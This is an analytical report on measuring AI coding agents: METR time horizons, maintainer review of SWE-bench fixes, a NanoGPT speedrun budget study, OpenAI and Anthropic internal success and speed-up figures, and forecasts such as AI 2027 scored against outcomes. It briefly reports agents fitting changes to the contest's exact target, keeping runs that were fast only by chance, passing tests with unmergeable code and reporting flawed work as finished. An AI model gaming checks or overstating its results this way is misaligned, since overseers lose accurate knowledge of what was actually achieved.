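For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all already merged by their projects, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, and about half of the fixes that passed the tests weren't fit to merge.

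The human acceptance rate used as the benchmark is uncertain because it is based on 47 fixes. The standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score in the example could be between 42% and 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. Scores still fell by about half when METR used a more lenient standard, which counted any fix that was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

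The maintainers rejected fixes for not solving the problem, breaking other code or being badly written. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR also calculated time horizons from the same fixes, once using the tests and once using the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
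|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The exact values are unreliable because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks, but METR considers the large gap between the columns well established. The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. On the adjusted scale, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance, but the difference is no longer statistically significant when METR counts only models that were the best of their time.

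These agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025.

### What a budget buys

Agents are usually cheaper than human developers on tasks they can do. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. Ord has raised the possibility that costs grow faster than horizons, in which case part of the progress on METR's chart would come from spending more.

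Neither figure measures how much more an agent achieves with a larger budget. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on budgets below this level and less on budgets above it.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. As of April, AI agents had received credit for four of the recent records (METR, 2026).

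METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors said they had spent 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% speed-up, or about 14.5 hours per 1%. A language model estimated 10 hours per 1% from the code, which METR raised to about 16 because the model's estimates had been lower than the contributors' own figures. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500 per 1%.

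METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and five days to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds. The budget covered both the model and the computing time for its experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 did best:

1. It found improvements worth about 1.5% in total.
2. Its expenditure horizon was $3,300, which would buy about 1.3% of human improvement (3,300/2,500).
3. With the full $10,000, people would have achieved about 4%, far more than the agent.

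GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, two other models fell between $600 and $2,300, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. These last two had seemed to make progress, but training times vary a little from run to run, and an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will sometimes pick one that was fast by chance. When METR timed their final versions again, the gains disappeared.

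Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR considers its set-up wasteful. But cheaper experiments would hardly change the result for Opus 4.8, which ran out of good ideas before it had spent its budget. Even if its 1.5% gain had cost nothing, people could have matched it for $3,750, so its horizon couldn't have been higher than that.

### How uncertain the expenditure horizon is

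The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. METR recalculated the two best horizons with a lower and a higher figure.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true cost may well be above $2,500. METR leaves out another 500 hours that one contributor estimated he had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, compared with the 24 hours that the interviewed contributors reported for an average record. Including this time would roughly double the cost of human progress.

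The agents' results look weaker when the quality of their improvements is considered. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas mergeable, but these accounted for only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. He praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading data, and rejected changes that worked only because the agent had fitted them to the contest's exact target. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". Opus 4.8's mergeable work achieved about 0.9%, which people could match for $2,250.

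Results also depend on the starting record. An older record would leave more to improve, but when METR tried one, the models had memorized later records from their training data, so METR discarded those runs. The newer record already included some work by agents, which left fewer easy improvements.

METR estimates that people have put about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000, into the contest. It concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on it so far. METR didn't test people and agents working together, which could be more productive than either alone.

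### Long horizons and little uplift

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet developers who mostly used it and its predecessor were slower with AI on tasks averaging two hours. A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a draft, cleans it up if it is usable and otherwise does the task from scratch:

average time saved = p(T − f) − c

Here T is the time the task takes without AI, p is the chance that the draft is usable, f is the time needed to clean it up, and c is the time spent on prompting, waiting and checking. With a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the agent succeeds on about 35% of two-hour tasks. If cleanup takes 26 minutes, as METR estimated for code that passed the tests, the drafts save an average of 0.35 × (120 − 26), or 33 minutes. The developer loses time if c is longer than that. With a five-hour horizon,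 about that of the best models in late 2025, p rises to 69% and the drafts save 65 minutes. The formula therefore predicts the change of direction between METR's two trials, but it doesn't prove that better models caused it.

These chances of success also overstate how often a draft is usable, because the maintainers rejected about half of the code that had passed automatic tests. A rejected draft either needs more work, which increases f, or is useless, which lowers p.

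The developers' knowledge of their projects is another possible reason, but it explains less than it seems to. METR timed newcomers, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer. On tasks that take maintainers 1.3 hours, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be expected to pass the tests about 17% of the time if the tasks were as hard for it as METR tasks five times as long, and 44% of the time if they were only as hard as 1.3-hour METR tasks. It passed on 38%, which is closer to the second figure, though with 18 tasks the rate is imprecise. In these projects, meeting the maintainers' standards seems to have been a bigger obstacle than solving the problem.

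Saving one developer time can also create work for someone else. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on a Harvard study in which developers using AI produced 30% more code, but reviewing and merging took 49% longer and the amount of finished software didn't rise significantly.

The NanoGPT results have a different explanation, since no developer had to check the agents' work along the way. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes, but a 1% improvement takes specialists about 16 hours. Even if a newcomer could make that improvement in 16 hours, GPT-5 would have only about a one-in-five chance of success, based on the horizon curve. People had also spent two years looking for improvements before the agents started, whereas most of METR's tasks only require the agent to find a solution that works.

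## Records of agents' work inside companies

Agents in the NanoGPT contest have one goal, measured by time, but staff at an AI company give their agents much more varied work, such as watching training runs, answering questions about internal tools and writing code that has to work with a colleague's. The first detailed figures on how often such work succeeds appeared in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September 2026. The company followed it with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November.

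The tasks that agents do inside companies aren't selected for automatic grading, so the usual criticism that benchmark tasks are too tidy doesn't apply to them. But outsiders have to trust the company's own grading, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

### How OpenAI counts a success

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge how each task turned out. OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome stayed uncertain and grouped the rest by the estimated time a human would need. METR timed people on most of its earlier tasks, whereas OpenAI's task lengths are all estimates.

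Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the measured success rate considerably. If a fifth of tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded on half of the others, the true success rate could be from 40% to 60%. The monthly figures may also be noisy. OpenAI's September charts omit any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, but even with 50 independent sessions, a 50% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64%.

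The September report counted tasks as successful even if a person had intervened, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November report counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. OpenAI had updated its method by then, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the November figures shouldn't be compared with the September charts. The November report includes its own figures for March.

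| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cites these rates as evidence that agents do much more on their own than they did in spring. It also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, in which case some of the rise would not be due to better models.

### What agents do well and badly

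The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's breakdown covers 1 August to 18 October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) include more of this breakdown than the report's summary does.

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
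|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (whole category) | 69% |
| Analysis (whole category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs finished models for users. It has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, which may be why agents do so badly at it. Task length could also explain some of the spread in results, if monitoring tasks are typically shorter than inference tasks.

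These differences show how much the mix of tasks could affect the overall success rate. If researchers gave agents only monitoring and inference code, in equal parts, the rate would be 52%. If they noticed that agents were better at monitoring code and raised its share to 70%, the rate would rise to 63% with the same model.

Other records at OpenAI don't depend on the classifier. The number of posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help fell during 2026, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where posts rose to make up for the drop. One team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Both changes are consistent with the 72% success rate on technical questions. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed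 entirely to agents.

Spending on agents grew much faster than their success rate. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. METR assumed that a human expert costs $143.61 an hour, or about $1,150 for an eight-hour day, so the median researcher's daily agent use in October cost about as much as two days of expert work. The heaviest tenth of users each ran at least $23,000 worth a day. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributes the increase partly to more activity and partly to more expensive models and changes in the scaffold. The higher success rates may therefore have cost more per task, which OpenAI's headline figures don't show.

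In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Another survey asked 101 staff about a hypothetical trade, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep their agents.

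They also say that agents lack judgment about what to try, and that work agents report as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix. Pretraining researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some of them described working out ideas with Codex in conversation. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote between January and August.

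### Naam's case against the charts

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that company records contradict METR's chart and the forecasts based on it. He uses the 80% horizon and draws on OpenAI's reports and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. The DeepMind chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

Naam compares these records with what benchmarks would predict. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That rule gives an estimate of the horizon for newer models that METR hasn't tested. Epoch AI puts recent growth at 14 points a year, which would be 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

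| Company | 80% horizon on real work | Benchmark estimate divided by real work | Implied benchmark estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 min (adjusted) | 33 | About 9 hours |
| Google | 9 min | 41 | About 6 hours |

The last column comes from multiplying Naam's figures. He raised OpenAI's number to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools agents use, so the unadjusted horizon is even shorter. He adds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks or the scenario *AI 2027* would have predicted.

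If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmarks by only about 20 months, assuming a doubling every four months. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more serious, because then no fixed delay can correct the forecasts.

### One set of records, two horizons

OpenAI's two bands give two points per date, just enough to draw METR's S-shaped curve. The fit below is this report's own calculation, not a result OpenAI published.

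1. Represent each band by its geometric midpoint, √(2 × 4) = 2.83 hours and √(4 × 8) = 5.66 hours. These are exactly one doubling apart.
2. Convert the success rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For March, 23% becomes −1.21 and 13% becomes −1.90. For October, 46% becomes −0.16 and 35% becomes −0.62.
3. Subtract to get the slope per doubling of task length, which is 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October.
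4. Follow each curve back to shorter tasks until it reaches 50% and then 80%.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 min | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | About 13 min | About 16 min | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, not far behind METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam and his critics could both be reading the records correctly if they are looking at different horizons.

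The horizons diverge because agents improved most on the longer tasks. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours, which flattened the curve. The first 80% horizon METR published for Claude Opus 4.5 was short for the same reason.

The 80% figures are much less certain, because they come from extending the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in OpenAI's shorter band. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and at 38% it would be 7 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.0 and 2.4 hours in both cases. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted the success rates first and this fit uses the unadjusted ones.

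The fit shows that the published bands are compatible with fast growth in the 50% horizon and almost none in the 80% horizon, but it can't establish that the 80% horizon stood still. Naam, who had the monthly series, also found slow growth at 80%, which makes it more believable than two points alone would.

A flat curve may also reflect the variety of the work more than its length. Suppose 30% of short requests are of a kind that agents complete 29% of the time, which is their success rate at building training environments. Even if agents completed all the remaining short requests, their overall success rate would be 79%, so they would have no 80% horizon, although most of the work would be safe to delegate. Success rates by kind of work are more useful than either horizon for deciding what to delegate.

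In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the October curve, an agent working without help would complete about 17% of tasks that take a person 24 hours, a rate few employers would consider dependable. This doesn't refute the announcement, which allowed for human direction and promised no success rate.

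### Harder requests and faster humans

One reply to Naam is that people give models more demanding tasks as the models improve. If researchers give agents easy two-hour tasks in March and harder two-hour tasks in October, the success rate understates the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this reply, using records of OpenAI's Codex. Since the start of 2026, the share of individual users who submit at least one task estimated at more than eight hours of human work has risen nearly tenfold.

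This shows that people are requesting longer tasks, but OpenAI's bands already separate tasks by length, so the reply holds only if tasks of the same length have become harder. That seems plausible, but researchers who learn what agents are bad at would push the rate the other way, and OpenAI's warning is consistent with either effect. Settling the question would require running a fixed set of real tasks again with each new model.

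The other reply is that METR and OpenAI may be estimating times for different people. METR's hours are those of a skilled newcomer. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own staff would take, they would be much shorter for the same work. Naam accepts that an expert can be up to ten times as fast as METR's times imply, but objects that the gap is 33-fold or more. Dividing by ten leaves a factor of 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google, or seven to eight months of progress at one doubling every four months.

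At a 50% success rate, the difference in human times could explain almost all of the gap between the two records. Press accounts gave GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a work week on METR's new tasks. Taken as 40 hours, that is 18 times the 2.2 hours in the fit, which matches the upper end of the gap METR found between contractors and its own maintainers on a handful of issues. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff used more than one model in October.

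Differences in human task times explain the level of the 80% horizon better than its slow growth, because multiplying all the times by a constant leaves the doubling time unchanged. Harder requests could explain the slow growth, but only if the short tasks were the main ones that became harder, because success on long tasks rose quickly. On the present evidence, Naam is right that agents' reliability on everyday work has improved much more slowly than the length of the tasks they can sometimes complete. He goes too far in calling the charts "wrong", since the same records show nearly the growth expected from the charts at the 50% level.

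### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked at Anthropic to try to find out whether AI research as a whole had become faster, which even a perfect count of completed tasks wouldn't show. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes METR's report at length, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, internal surveys and about 15 interviews.

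The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

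METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, again with wide uncertainty. If that share applies to the additional 0.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of it, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and rarely makes a significant contribution on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

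Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be good, but METR's attribution remains an expert opinion with most of the argument missing.

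Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year, and the company's August risk report put the speed-up below that. Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast writes that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models. METR's interval is too wide to show from the data alone whether the speed-up was above or below 2 in August.

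### Other explanations for the speed-up

Toby Ord interprets the same index scores as a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to bring a one-off jump in ability. A hypothetical index might rise by 10 points a year and then gain 19 in one year. Its growth rate may have risen to 19 points a year, or it may have risen to 14 with a one-off jump of 5 points. The forecast gain for the next year would be 19 points in the first case and 14 in the second.

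Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part Anthropic left unredacted. METR said the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but this will persuade only readers who already trust METR's judgment. Ord's figure of 1.4 is within the range METR considers possible.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have a different explanation. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, and it remains unclear how much came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but spending also pays for staff, data, experiments and the agents themselves. A company that spends more on running agents increases both its inputs and its use of AI, so the two explanations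 may partly overlap.

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR thinks this could mean that Anthropic was catching up, or that it had tuned its models less to the tests. METR adds that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers. Rodriguez reports that Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on the finding but was convinced after testing it against public data.

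OpenAI's records show a smaller change. Its internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures across the industry since late 2024. However, TechRadar notes that the two indices combine different tests. Both periods are also recent, so the comparison would miss a speed-up that had begun by late 2024.

Since late 2025, Anthropic's models have very probably improved 1.4 to 2 times as fast on checkable tasks as they did before. The public evidence doesn't establish how much of the speedup AI caused.

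### Code written and research led by Claude

In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

Thomas Kwa (2026), lead author on METR's original time-horizon study, asked what the eightfold increase implies for research. He concluded under every economic model he tried that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

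A standard formula for combining two kinds of work shows how eight can shrink to about two:

research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here a is the weight of coding in research. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output is multiplied by 8^a, which is 2.8 if a is one half and 2 if a is one third. The weak point is Kwa's stated assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half of the lines in the new code are padding, the useful increase is fourfold, and the factors fall to 2 and 1.6.

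The share of code written by agents is even harder to interpret, because an agent can write 80% of the lines while people decide what it should write, review it and do everything else. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and agents now did 80% of it without taking up any of that time, the researcher would work about 1.7 times as fast. Time spent reviewing the code would lower that figure.

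A more direct measure is the share of research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it does the work from start to finish under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic measures a share of all its research work, while OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks people give them.

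Staff impressions are much more dramatic. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The developers in METR's first randomised trial had also misjudged their own speed, which is another reason not to take the 12-fold estimate literally.

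### Output outside the AI companies

Records from other developers also show a smaller gain in results than in code. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes) with AI, but pull requests vary in size, and someone still has to review them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked the work through to software releases. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the upper figure, developers did about 2.2 times as much coding per release. Some of the extra coding may have gone into bigger or better releases, which a count of releases doesn't measure. Much of the rest probably waited for a person to review it, test it or decide whether anyone needed it.

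## Forecasts compared with what happened, and how fast a verdict expires

Several forecasters have published numerical predictions of coding ability for specific dates, and enough time has passed to score some of them. The best-known forecast of 2025 was too high, and several later ones were too low.

### Forecasts that were too low

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would be somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She put a 20% chance on a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance on one above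 about 40.

Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, which left only one doubling to reach Cotra's year-end forecast, with ten months to go. The interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so she also looked at results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that were longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In March she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

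If press accounts of METR's November update are right, GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September, well above her January median and at the edge of her range. One such result doesn't make her a poor forecaster, since one outcome in five should land above a forecaster's 80th percentile. Her error came from relying mostly on the growth rate since 2019. Doubling Opus 4.5's five hours every four months would have given roughly 48 hours by the end of December.

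Her March guess may turn out a little high. Doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September gives about 85 hours at the end of the year, provided some company releases a model that good by then. However, METR's intervals are too wide to distinguish 85 hours from 100.

Cotra also doubts that horizons will mean much once they reach several weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several people, but a month of work can usually be divided, and she suspects that most projects lasting many months are bundles of shorter tasks. If so, agents that can do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size moving by dividing it up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

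The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to forecast the 80% horizon at the end of 2026. Models had nearly reached the panel's forecast by May.

### AI 2027, which was too high

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and it includes many dated predictions. One was that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, scored 74.9%.

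In the discussion under *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, one commenter cited a trend line for Anthropic's Sonnet models that reached about 84% by the deadline. The commenter still doubted that any model would score 85% in time, partly because the larger Opus models did no better than Sonnet, which suggested that the remaining tasks were very hard. That doubt was reasonable. OpenAI's later audit implied that an agent solving every sound task would score about 83.6%, so the forecast missed partly because the test was flawed and 85% was more than an agent could be expected to score honestly. The best score passed 85% in April 2026, about eight months late, when Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, probably with some help from memorized solutions.

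Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made a broader check in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which scores their own scenario. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change the scenario expects in 12 months takes about 18 months. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The grade depends on how they combine the results. Their main averages range from 58% to 66%. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider those figures a worse guide. A note from July 2026 raises the overall figure to about 75% on newer data. The two forecasters still concluded that their predictions had been too fast, even though people who grade their own forecasts have a reason to be generous.

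The scenario also overestimated time horizons. According to Naam, it projected that by late 2026 agents would complete tasks that take people months. Two working months are about 334 hours, roughly eight times the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. That gap is three doublings, or a year of progress if each doubling takes four months. Naam estimates that the projection is more than a hundred times too high when compared with the records of real work at OpenAI and Google.

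### Forecasters who changed their minds

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected too much progress in 2025 and then too little afterwards. At the start of 2025 he saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 18 minutes on the tasks METR was using then. Greenblatt then lowered his probability that AI could do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years.

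Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-5's original measurement gives a horizon of 11 hours by September 2026, or 18 hours from METR's later estimate of 214 minutes for the same model. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours is two to four times as long. Opus 4.6 was the first model to reach eight hours, about six months after the date by which he had thought it possible.

A reader had asked under his post whether he was inferring too much from one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Later measurements support that objection. His revision was modest, though, and it was reasonable to infer slower growth from the data he had.

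He seems to have underestimated 2026 in another respect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that he expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. The top of his range only reaches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, another forecast from early 2026, argued that horizons were growing tenfold a year because of a rapid increase in reinforcement learning. It said growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizable share of computing power. Tenfold annual growth means a doubling every 3.6 months, the figure press accounts gave in November. The slowdown hadn't appeared by September 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

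After *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier again. Its forecasts use two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading AI company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose between them for coding work. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly an AI good enough that the company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

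| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates overall; Kokotajlo's chance of SAR before 2029: 50% |
| November 2026 | All of the forecasters: SAR likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A commenter on a copy of that post gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research. After more thought, the commenter took back part of the comparison with the project's forecasts and said these views "aren't that stable on reflection", which is a reason not to treat any single median as a measurement.

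In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether it would be finite, and people disagree about how much faster than exponential the growth will be. They prefer to use uplift. They subtract 1 from it, because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, and extend the doubling trend of the remainder. If uplift is 1.5 today, the next doublings take it to 2, 3 and 5. Uplift is a more relevant measure, but it is hard to estimate, as METR's trials showed with their missing tasks and unreliable self-reports.

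The November dates depend on METR's investigation at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that the pace of progress doubled, attribute 80% of the increase to AI, and get an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. This would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and the same 80%, the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6, so the five-month lead is very uncertain. The lead doesn't contradict the 65% grade, because the grade compares many measures of progress during 2025, while the lead concerns how much AI contributed to research by October 2026.

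*Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%. It also argues that forecasters should have revised their forecasts earlier, because AI companies were already reporting much the same thing.

### How far ahead a straight line could see

The simplest forecast extends the trend line on a logarithmic chart. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it, tested this method. It fitted a line to the horizons of leading models released in 2023 and 2024, then compared the line with eight later leading models. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6.

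A factor of 3.6 is 1.85 doublings, so at the 129-day doubling time estimated for the whole period since 2023, the old line was about eight months behind. The eight misses aren't independent of each other, because a single lasting speedup in progress would put every later model above the line.

It also wasn't a forecast anyone could have made in 2024. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and remeasured older models in 2026, and the researchers chose where to split the data after they knew the later results. They note that changes in the mix of tasks may also have affected the result.

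Another check starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 and applies two doubling times from METR's first study.

| | February 2026 | September 2026 | Reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days (models since 2019) | 3.2 h | 6.4 h | March 2028 |
| Doubling every 143 days (models since 2024) | 5.3 h | 15 h | March 2027 |
| Reported | 12 h | About 40 h | September 2026 |

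The last reading comes from press accounts and a newer set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. Extrapolation correctly predicted that growth would stay at least exponential for another year and a half, when many people expected it to level off. It was much less reliable for dates. The faster trend line predicted a 40-hour horizon about six months later than it was reached, and the slower one 18 months later.

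Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to models released between 2023 and April 2026 and projected that a model would reach a work-week horizon around December 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached that horizon about three months early, if the press accounts are right. The projected dates for the next thresholds depend heavily on where the trend line starts.

| Horizon | Fit to models since 2023 | Fit to models since 2019 |
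|---|---|---|
| One work week, 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| One work month, 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| One work month, 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |

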